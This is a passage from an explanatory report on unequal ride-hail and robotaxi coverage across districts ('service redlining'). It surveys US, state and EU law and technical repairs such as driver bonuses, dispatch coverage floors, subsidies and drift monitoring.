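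Even this approach fails when each company treats both districts equally, as in the earlier example of two fleets with a 16-point joint gap. A claim against either company would probably fail at the first step because its own service has no disparity. Blaming a shared map wouldn't help. New Jersey requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that a vendor's system complies with the law, but only where the company's own policy has a disparate impact.

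### The federal retreat since April 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change how agencies write and enforce their rules.

On December 10, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice published *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, which removed disparate-impact liability from the department's rules for recipients of federal money. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program noted that the department took no public comments. The program predicted that other agencies would follow because the Justice Department reviews their Title VI rules.

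The change that matters most for rides is the U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) final rule, which took effect on June 11, 2026. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) announced a similar change in July. The Department of Health and Human Services removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in a rule issued on July 24, effective immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

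The transportation rule probably affects buses more than robotaxis. Under federal guidance, large transit agencies were supposed to check major service changes for disparate impact before making them, but a robotaxi company without federal funding never had that duty. The rule could still affect robotaxi service if transit agencies replace bus routes with robotaxis, because an agency would no longer face federal disparate-impact liability for a contract that left some districts with worse service.

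In January, the federal housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). Deleting the rules wouldn't overturn *Inclusive Communities*, because that decision interprets the Fair Housing Act itself.

The Justice Department's June opinion on employment has less force than these rules. *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional* (Djuric, 2026) points out that the opinion isn't binding and can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. But the opinion does show how a company might defend itself. The department would require plaintiffs to prove that a disparity didn't result from social conditions outside the employer's control, and most fleets don't control residential segregation.

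### State and city laws that still apply

State and city laws now offer the best chance of a disparate-impact claim against a fleet, but they vary greatly. New Jersey's rules clarify how officials and courts analyze claims under the existing statute and don't create new liability, according to the state's explanation, reproduced in Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025). New York City's human rights law also allows disparate-impact claims against providers of public accommodations.

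Washington, DC's Human Rights Act is especially relevant because it covers practices with a discriminatory effect and prohibits discrimination based on where people live. A resident could therefore challenge how a fleet treats a neighborhood without arguing that the neighborhood is a stand-in for race. California's main civil-rights law for businesses, the Unruh Act, covers every kind of business but generally requires proof of intent, so residents of California, where Waymo has some of its largest markets, have a weaker claim than residents of New Jersey.

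Several newer state measures don't cover riders. Barnes & Thornburg's *States Are Passing Their Own Disparate Impact Laws* (2026) reports that Illinois added disparate-impact protection on July 31, 2026, but it applies to employers, starting January 1, 2027. New York State's recent amendment also concerns employment. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections. NFHA (2026) lists the guidance's subjects as housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, which leaves out transportation.

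Federal agencies can also pressure states through funding. The National Law Review describes a lawsuit, co-led by California and Illinois, over federal guidance for state agencies that handle housing complaints. The states allege that the guidance prohibits those agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims even where state law recognizes them.

### Broken promises to customers

A company that advertises a service and quietly provides a worse one can be liable without proof of discrimination. The District of Columbia sued Amazon on this basis. According to Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*, the claims included failing to tell existing and prospective members how the exclusion would affect delivery speeds. The District didn't have to show that the policy harmed Black residents more than others, and a genuine safety concern wouldn't have excused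 a misleading advertisement.

Kelley Drye advises companies to make repeated, conspicuous disclosures, especially to customers who may get irregular service. It also warns that attorneys general may treat internal policies that treat groups of customers materially differently as a sign of deception. Deception law is therefore of limited use against poor service, since a company can comply by admitting that its service is poor.

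Customers usually have weaker grounds for complaint over individual rides than over memberships. Someone who sees a 19-minute wait before booking hasn't been deceived about that wait. A rider's claim would be stronger if the app repeatedly showed 5 minutes and the car took 19, or if the rider had paid for a subscription in advance. When several fleets avoid a district, residents can be left with no way home even if each fleet describes its own service truthfully.

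Federal law also prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission used this law against Passport, a group of car dealers that it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. A similar claim against a fleet wouldn't have to involve a false statement. But only the commission can enforce this law, and such a case seems unlikely under the current administration.

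### Agreements between rivals

Antitrust law is designed for cases involving several companies, but it requires an agreement between them. It prohibits rivals from dividing a city among themselves or agreeing to stay out of a district, regardless of the residents' race. It generally doesn't prohibit them from staying away if each decides separately after looking at the same costs, even if each knows what the others are doing.

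Service data can provide clues about whether companies coordinated. Uber, Lyft and Via all favored the same busy parts of New York, which suggests they didn't divide the territory among themselves. They could still have agreed to neglect the same places, but an investigator would need messages or other evidence of coordination to show that.

Responsibility is harder to determine when competing fleets use the same supplier. Buying the same forecast as a rival isn't an agreement with that rival. The case for an agreement would be stronger if the supplier pooled the fleets' confidential data and each fleet followed its recommendations on the understanding that the others would too. The Justice Department made a related argument about rents in its complaint against RealPage.

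Antitrust law can also get in the way of fixing service redlining. If three fleets agreed that each would cover the district on certain nights, they would be dividing a market, even if residents benefited. A state can protect such an arrangement by clearly authorizing and actively supervising it. A city that wants fleets to coordinate should therefore get state authority first rather than rely on an informal promise among the companies.

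### Permits and common carriers

Taxi regulation addresses missing service more directly. *Regulating Robotaxis* describes the traditional bargain, in which many cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares, and in return required them to serve riders regardless of race, sex, class or neighborhood. Profits from busy places and times were supposed to pay for service at other places and times. A new company without those duties could take only the profitable trips, a practice called creamskimming, and leave the existing companies unable to pay for the rest.

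Taxi drivers often ignored their duty to serve. Many people hailed a taxi in Manhattan, named an address in Brooklyn and watched the driver leave. But in many US cities that deregulated taxis between the 1960s and 1980s, fares rose and service got worse, and most of the large ones brought regulation back. This history supports having some duty to serve, but also suggests that a written duty isn't enough.

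Uber and Lyft avoided much of this regulation by persuading state legislatures to create a separate category for ride-hail companies, with no limits on entry or fares. Arizona applies its ride-hail rules to robotaxis, except those that make sense only for human drivers. The remaining rules cover matters such as insurance, receipts and telling riders the fare, so a district that a robotaxi fleet neglects has little to enforce under this kind of permit.

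California requires robotaxi companies to give the Public Utilities Commission a passenger safety plan and detailed data on each request and ride, including pickup and drop-off locations. The commission's 2020 decision also made better transportation for disadvantaged communities one of its goals. But this goal doesn't set a minimum level of service, so the commission could find a large gap in service to these communities without finding that a company breached its permit.

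Common-carrier law imposes a more general duty. A common carrier offers to carry any member of the public who pays, and traditionally may not refuse people without a good reason. The duty usually covers only the service the carrier already offers, so it wouldn't force a company to enter a new district. It could help people inside a service area if the app accepts their requests but cars seldom arrive. States differ on whether ride-hail companies count as common carriers, and where those companies are exempt, a robotaxi company might argue that it is too.

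*Regulating Robotaxis* proposes keeping one part of the older duty by requiring "rider-neutral" fares. Companies could vary fares with distance, demand and expected driving without passengers, but not with a rider's past choices or estimated willingness to pay. This would stop a company from charging someone more after inferring that they had given up their car. Companies would also have to report every fare to a regulator.

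The article suggests limiting demand-based prices to areas no smaller than a census tract or neighborhood. That wouldn't stop a company from charging more throughout a district, and in a segregated city those areas can still separate Black and white residents. According to the article, publishing fares might also help rivals keep prices high, but this probably wouldn't make much difference because their algorithms could coordinate anyway.

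A duty to serve is harder to impose on delivery companies than on ride companies. Since 1994, federal law has largely barred states and cities from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of companies that carry goods by truck. A city that ordered delivery vans into a particular ZIP code would probably face a challenge under that law. For rides, the more common obstacle is a state law that prevents cities from writing their own rules.

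### Discrimination and AI law in the European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services offered to the public, including by private companies. It bans indirect discrimination, which is a seemingly neutral practice that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it didn't discriminate. Claimants sue under the national laws that implement the directive.

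The closest precedent concerns electricity meters. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the supplier CHEZ mounted meters about 20 feet up, where customers couldn't easily read them, while elsewhere it put them near eye level. CHEZ said it did this to prevent tampering. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma could bring a claim, because the practice harmed her too. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, which had to consider whether less harmful measures would have worked and whether the burden on everyone in the district was excessive.

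A company that withdrew its vans from a district after attacks on drivers would face much the same questions in Europe. A rider would still need to link the gap in service to ethnicity, since the directive doesn't protect people because of their income or address. In 2017, the Court held that a person's country of birth isn't enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, which can make claims harder in districts with immigrants from many countries. Many European governments also collect little data on ethnicity, so an auditor might have no equivalent of the US census figures. And the directive applies to particular practices, so two companies with equal refusal rates would again be difficult to hold liable.

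The EU's AI Act adds little protection for riders. It imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to assess credit, screen job applicants or price health insurance. It doesn't list ordinary programs for dispatching cars, setting fares or drawing delivery zones as high-risk. A program that assigns work to human drivers based on their behavior or personal traits can qualify, but because of its effects on workers. If a fleet uses a general-purpose language model, the model's developer has duties that began in August 2025, but these mostly concern documentation, copyright and severe risks, and don't set a standard for who gets a car.

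Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with final deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters to drivers and job applicants, but a passenger in a neglected district gains little from the Act either way. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by AI.

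### Assigning the duty in advance

A legislature can decide in advance who must act if a gap in service appears, even if every company can truthfully show that it broke no rule. It could assign the duty to a person inside each company or to the market as a whole.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; originally from 2019) makes an early case for duties inside companies. Katyal argues that people can't rely only on the state to control biased algorithms, because legislators have been reluctant to act and companies know far more about their own systems. Katyal proposes tools including codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection. A fleet's impact statement could compare expected waits by district before a launch, and whistleblower protection could help an analyst who found a gap between districts that managers preferred to ignore.

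The law could go further and require each company to appoint a named officer with authority over pricing, forecasting and dispatch, who would have to calculate coverage by district and act on a large gap. There is a precedent in British banking, where regulators have been able since 2016 to penalize senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent violations in their areas. Such a duty would remove the advantage of not looking at the data. Residents and regulators would also have someone to question without first having to work out which program caused the delay.

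The company might appoint a scapegoat. An officer who signs reports but can't move cars or change the forecast would resemble the powerless dispatcher who takes the blame after a failure. Even a powerful officer can fix only one company's service. In the example with the 16-point joint gap, each officer could honestly certify that their own fleet treated the two districts equally.

A market-wide coverage obligation would apply to that case. *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes a model for emergencies, in which officials decide how many cars the state needs and divide the responsibility among companies by market share. The state would compensate them for keeping the extra cars, and drills would test whether they were ready. A city or state could adapt this to everyday service by setting a maximum wait for each district. Enforcing that limit would require proof that residents had waited too long,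 but not proof of race, intent or causation.

But dividing the duty equally could waste cars. In the earlier example, the spread-out district produced 10 requests every ten minutes. If one fleet had 12 cars there and received all the requests, access would be about 64 percent. If three fleets each had 4 cars and received a third of the requests, access would be only 37.5 percent, because each rider could use only a third of the cars. The regulator could instead let one company provide the service while the others pay, or require the apps to share requests.

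California already uses a similar arrangement for wheelchair users. Ride-hail companies collect five cents per trip for a fund that supports accessible transportation, and a company that provides enough accessible service can avoid the charge. A coverage fund could work the same way for neglected districts. A new company with only a few cars could pay its share instead of sending cars to those districts.

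The main objection is that someone has to pay for trips that companies would rather not provide. If other riders pay through higher fares, some of them will be poor too. A heavy obligation could also discourage new companies from entering, while exempting them would bring back creamskimming. *Regulating Robotaxis* is skeptical of local place-based subsidies because equalizing the cost of travel would encourage sprawl. It favors helping people with low incomes directly.

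That objection is strong for distant suburbs but weaker for a compact Black neighborhood surrounded by areas with good service, because serving it wouldn't encourage anyone to build farther out. Money for fares also does little for residents if no car will come, although more paying customers might eventually attract one. A legislature could limit the cost by requiring companies to serve or pay only after the regulator had found a persistent gap across all fleets. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests a similar approach to high fares, in which regulators have the power to set fares but use it only if a dominant company ignores a warning.

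## Repairing coverage and monitoring the result

The right repair depends on whether individual drivers, one company's dispatch program or several competing companies decide where the cars go. The evidence for these repairs comes almost entirely from models and simulations.

### Paying drivers to work farther out

Suppose drivers in the earlier example with two equal fleets earned a flat $15 per ride. The fleets served 94 percent of requests in the compact district and 61 percent in the spread-out one. If each fleet instead paid $11.50 per ride in the compact district and $18.90 in the spread-out one, those shares would change to 87 and 78 percent. Average pay per ride would still be $15, and drivers would earn about 7 percent more per hour because each fleet would complete more rides. These figures leave out the time spent carrying passengers. Including it would reduce the difference in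 pay that drivers need between the two districts.

Some companies already give drivers a bonus for long pickups, and as far as Ghili and Kumar know, passengers pay all of it. Their model suggests that the company should pay part of it, unless the district is too sparse to be worth serving. Each driver who moves to the district shortens pickups there, which attracts other drivers without a further increase in the bonus.

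The right bonus is hard to calculate from existing data. In one version of Ghili and Kumar's analysis of Ride Austin, cutting the expected pickup time by 7 minutes did about as much to keep drivers working as doubling the fare. In a version without controls for time and place, the cut had to be more than an hour to have the same effect. A company would do better to try several bonuses and see where drivers go.

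A bonus per ride may also fail to restart service that has collapsed. In the example with three fleets, all the drivers ended up in the compact district, waiting 41 minutes between passengers. The first driver to return to the spread-out district would wait about 83 minutes. Paying 67 percent more per ride would keep eight of a fleet's 13 drivers there, but it would not attract the first one. The company could instead guarantee hourly earnings until enough drivers had arrived.

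### Adding a coverage floor to dispatch

A company that controls its cars can require its program to keep some of them spread out. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* tests this with 18,000 simulated cars in central Shenzhen, using demand from 2016 taxi records. Its method, mean-field reinforcement learning, models one typical car and the distribution of the whole fleet, which is much easier than modeling how each car affects all the others. The operator doesn't have to retrain the program when the fleet grows or shrinks.

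Every 20 minutes, the program decides which empty cars should move and where. It tries to maximize

$$\text{reward} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{share of cars matched with riders} - \text{mismatch})$$

The mismatch is 0 when available cars have the same distribution as requests and 1 when the two don't overlap. With this reward alone, the fleet sends cars wherever the records show demand, so it would repeat any neglect reflected in those records.

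The coverage floor works against this. If $q_i$ is the share of available cars in zone $i$, the floor is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i \ge C$$

The quantity $H$, called entropy, is highest when every zone has the same share of cars and lowest when all the cars are in one zone. The researchers set $C$ as a percentage of the highest possible value and gave rivers and parks no weight. The formula printed in the paper omits the first $q_i$ and so would reward crowding, but the paper's description fits the standard version above.

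Training repeats four steps:

1. The program estimates the chance that a car in each place will find a rider.
2. It searches for the movement rule with the highest total reward, after adding $\log(H-C)$ to the reward. This term falls without limit as $H$ approaches $C$, so the search avoids rules that come close to breaking the floor.
3. It runs the rule for a simulated evening and records which cars find riders.
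4. It uses those records to improve its estimates.

The results settled after two rounds, and training took about 25 minutes. The finished program could position all 18,000 cars in under a second, while two conventional methods needed 12 and 19 minutes.

Raising the floor from zero to 50 percent of the maximum reduced the share of cars matched with riders by less than 5 percent in the best case. The reduction became large only when the floor was very high. The paper doesn't report revenue. If every ride earned the same amount, revenue would fall about as much as matches in percentage terms, but profit could fall much further. A company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit would lose half its profit if revenue fell by 5 percent and costs stayed the same. Extra trips by empty cars would raise costs.

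The floor also helped when demand was higher than recorded. The researchers added 1,300 requests in a quiet corner of the map. Programs with a floor served 70 to 85 percent of them, while the conventional methods served 30 to 40 percent. The program trained without a floor did worst. This is encouraging for neglected districts, where records tend to understate demand.

However, a citywide floor doesn't protect any particular district. The simulation has 471 usable zones. If ten of them had no cars and the rest had equal numbers, entropy would still be 99.7 percent of the maximum. Those ten zones could form a single neighborhood of about 3 square kilometers. A company repairing a known gap therefore needs a separate requirement for that district, such as a maximum wait. The researchers list local constraints as future work. Their simulation also assumes that there is only one company and that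 every car obeys its instructions, which fits a robotaxi fleet better than one with human drivers.

### Fairer waits and fairer delays

Some methods directly try to make service more even. *HCRide* (2025) assigns ride requests to human drivers. It penalizes long waits and waits that differ from a target for the district and hour, while limiting how often drivers are sent to places they avoid. In simulations based on real orders, average waits were 5.5 percent shorter in Shenzhen and 7.2 percent shorter in New York than with a dispatcher that uses only current requests. On a five-minute wait, that is about 17 to 22 seconds. The paper's measure of unfairness between regions fell by 13 and 15 percent.

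Service redlining could count as fair under the method's definition of a fair wait. A district's target wait rises with the number of requests per driver who prefers to work there. Suppose two districts each have 100 requests, but 50 drivers prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. If the target wait is 4 minutes in the first, it could be 20 minutes in the second. Drivers' avoidance of a Black neighborhood would then justify longer waits for its residents. A version that aimed for equal waits everywhere shortened average waits almost as much, by 5.3 and 7.0 percent, so efficiency is a weak reason to accept unequal targets.

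*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) deals with delays after an automated car has set off. At regular intervals, its method picks the cars that have lost the most time, up to a fixed number, and reroutes them around recent congestion. In the table, slowdown is travel time divided by the time the same trip would take on empty streets. The gap is the standard deviation of average slowdown across the areas where trips began, after accounting for trip length.

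| City | Average slowdown, without and with rerouting | Gap between starting areas, without and with rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 3.45, 2.84 | 1.01, 0.56 |
| Chicago | 17.31, 17.09 | 4.54, 4.16 |
| San Francisco | 4.60, 4.51 | 1.23, 1.20 |

The gain was large in Manhattan but not in the other cities. In Chicago, a rival method had a smaller gap of 3.83 but a higher average slowdown of 19.17. The slowdowns are extreme because the simulation is a stress test, with about one car per intersection and all cars starting at once. Letting delayed cars go first without changing their routes can make the outcome less equal, even though the rule sounds fair. In Manhattan, the gap under this method was 1.32, compared with 1.01 without rerouting.

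A company could use both kinds of method, since one affects the wait for a car and the other the ride itself.

### Bringing several fleets back

A subsidy can make a district worth serving, but its cost depends on how many companies share the riders. Suppose it costs $30 an hour to keep a car on the road, and each ride in the spread-out district earns $8 after its own costs. By the earlier cutoff formula, a single company would need to earn at least $8.94 per ride to serve the district, so a subsidy of about $1 per ride would be enough. If three companies shared the requests, each would need $15.49 per ride, which would take a subsidy of about $7.50. A city could save money by letting companies bid for the right to serve the district alone.

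At those minimum amounts, the most profitable plan would serve only half the requests. The contract should therefore set a target for access, and the city should pay for completed rides instead of the hours cars spend in the district.

A city with the legal authority could also require a minimum level of service. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* compares this with taxing ride-hailing to subsidize public transit. In its model, robotaxis improve access to transportation overall but widen the gaps between places and between groups of people. A minimum service level narrows the gap between places, while the transit subsidy can narrow both gaps. This is presumably because a faster pickup does little for someone who can't afford the fare.

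### Competition and the size of fleets

More competition helps a poor district only if lower fares outweigh the effect of smaller fleets. In the earlier pricing example, no one in the poorer district would pay more than $25, and 30 percent would accept a single company's fare of $17.50. If that company served 81 percent of requests, about 24 percent of the people who wanted a ride would get one. If a second company entered and the fare fell to $12, 52 percent would accept it. Even if the two fleets served only 61 percent of requests, about 32 percent of people would get a ride. The true gain would be smaller, because the same cars would have to handle more requests.

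If the two companies' pricing programs instead learned to keep the fare at $17.50, only 18 percent would get a ride, fewer than with a single company. With three fleets, the spread-out district in the example has no service, so a lower fare wouldn't help.

Ghili and Kumar's warning about breaking up a large ride-hail company applies mainly if its successors would be too small. They estimate the minimum for New York at 3.29 to 3.64 million rides a month. If a regulator had split Uber in two at its July 2017 size, each successor would have had 4.3 million, which is above the minimum, but a split in three would have left each with only 2.9 million.

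They advise New York to be cautious about shrinking Lyft and especially Via, whether through limits on driver licenses, a minimum wage or congestion taxes. Shrinking Uber would have carried little risk.

Drivers who work for two apps could reduce the harm from a breakup, but Ghili and Kumar argue that this works fully only if the apps match riders as one system. A request would then go to an Uber driver around the corner rather than a Lyft driver across town. Shared matching could in principle keep the companies and their fares separate while restoring the advantage of a large fleet.

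### Fleets with both drivers and robotaxis

Rules designed for human drivers may have different effects once a company can replace those drivers with automated cars. *Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) models a profit-seeking company that uses both and applies the model to San Francisco. In the model, the company sends its automated cars to the busiest areas, which pushes human drivers toward the suburbs, lowers their earnings and makes service more unequal between places. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 model, described earlier, the company does the reverse in some cases, so a city should check where robotaxis pick people up before it writes a rule.

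In the model, a moderate minimum wage helps drivers and barely affects passengers. Above a certain wage, though, the company replaces most of its drivers with automated cars. The same could happen in a city that relies on higher driver pay to repair coverage, if it raises pay too far.

Ao and colleagues also tested a rule that banned robotaxis from picking up passengers in busy areas but let them drop passengers off there. The ban made service more equal across areas and raised drivers' earnings, but passengers in the busy areas got worse service.

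New York and Hong Kong already have similar rules for taxis of certain colors. New York's green taxis can't pick up passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan. A city can use pickup locations to check compliance, but even full compliance doesn't guarantee good coverage, because a ban on working downtown doesn't require anyone to work elsewhere. The number of green taxis fell sharply as ride-hail apps grew.

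A minimum-service rule is harder to check because the city has to know who failed to get a ride. The models assume that companies comply, so they don't show how well such a rule would work in practice.

### Monitoring the combined result

After a repair begins, the city should keep measuring how many people can't get a car from any fleet, using the audit's methods, such as matched records and relative outflow. If 20 districts need repair and the city can't start everywhere at once, it could choose the first ten at random and compare them with the other ten. This would separate the effect of the repair from a citywide change such as a new competitor.

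An early warning would let the city act before residents lose service. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, whose credit simulation appeared earlier, propose a statistic that compares a system's recent decisions with the expected pattern:

$$M = 1 - \frac{D(P_\text{observed},\,P_\text{expected})}{\log 2}$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The statistic is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they do not overlap at all.

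They tested it on simulated decisions in eight categories, one of them prohibited. In half of the 200 runs, decisions shifted among the permitted categories for 70 steps before prohibited ones became more common. A second monitor tracked only the prohibited category. The researchers set both monitors to raise false alarms in no more than 5 percent of normal runs. The new statistic raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited decisions passed 10 percent, compared with 12 steps for the other monitor.

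Most of that advantage arises because the scenario includes a long period of change that only the new statistic could detect. If prohibited decisions had increased without an earlier shift, the new statistic might have given little or no extra warning. For a fleet, the test suggests watching where idle cars wait as well as how long riders wait, because cars may leave a district before service there fails.

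A single citywide statistic can miss serious harm to one district. Suppose ten districts each have 10 percent of pickups. If one falls to 2 percent and the rest are spread equally across the other nine, $M$ falls only from 1 to 0.978, so each district needs its own alarm.

The expected pattern also has to come from a coverage target, because if the company uses last year's trips, a district that was already neglected will look normal. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues add that the statistic can miss harm that leaves the monitored totals unchanged. For example, a district could keep its 10 percent of pickups while its wait times doubled.

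One proposal is to respond to an alarm in stages, first monitoring a program more closely, then restricting it, and finally shutting it down. Shutting down a dispatch program would leave residents with no cars, so a fleet operator should instead return to the last set of instructions that met the target.

### How repairs fail

**A zone can have available cars and still be poorly served.** The Shenzhen study counts a zone as accessible if it has at least one available car. When the researchers added 5,200 requests in the quiet corner, the zones there remained largely accessible, but even the best programs served fewer than half of the requests. A company could meet such a standard by parking a few cars in the district and having them turn down trips. The city can send test riders at random times and count a car as available only if it accepts the request and arrives.

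**A company can meet a limit on the average wait by providing quick rides when few people need them.** In the earlier comparison of measures, the district's average wait was only 6 minutes despite the 19-minute wait in the morning, so the company would comply with a rule that limited the average to 8 minutes. It could lower the average further by offering quick rides late at night. To guard against this, the rule can set a separate limit for each part of the day and count people who gave up as well as those who got a car.

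Averages over different routes can mislead in the same way. Salazar, Betancur Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *On Accessibility Fairness in Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, modeled 4,000 automated cars working alongside transit, cycling and walking in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. They measured unfairness as the minutes by which trips exceeded 20. Planning for fairness instead of speed lengthened the average trip by about 7 seconds, from 12.51 to 12.62 minutes.

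The excess fell by 72 percent when the limit was applied to the average travel time between each pair of places, but by only 22 percent when it was applied to each route separately. If half of the travelers between two places take 10 minutes and half take 30, the average is 20, which can meet the limit even though half the trips exceed it. The city should therefore also report how many individual trips exceed the limit.

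**Improving service in one district can worsen it in the next.** Suppose two neighboring districts are like the spread-out one in the earlier example, and a single fleet keeps 12 cars in each, which gives both 64 percent access. A new rule requires 75 percent in the first district, which takes about 15.5 cars. If the company moves the extra 3.5 from the second district, access there falls to about 47.5 percent, and the fleet serves fewer people in total.

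The city can detect this by monitoring the surrounding districts and counting unserved people across the whole area. It can also forbid the company from meeting the target by pushing another district below the minimum. In this example, taking the 3.5 cars from a compact district with 20 cars would do much less harm, lowering access there from 95 to 93 percent.
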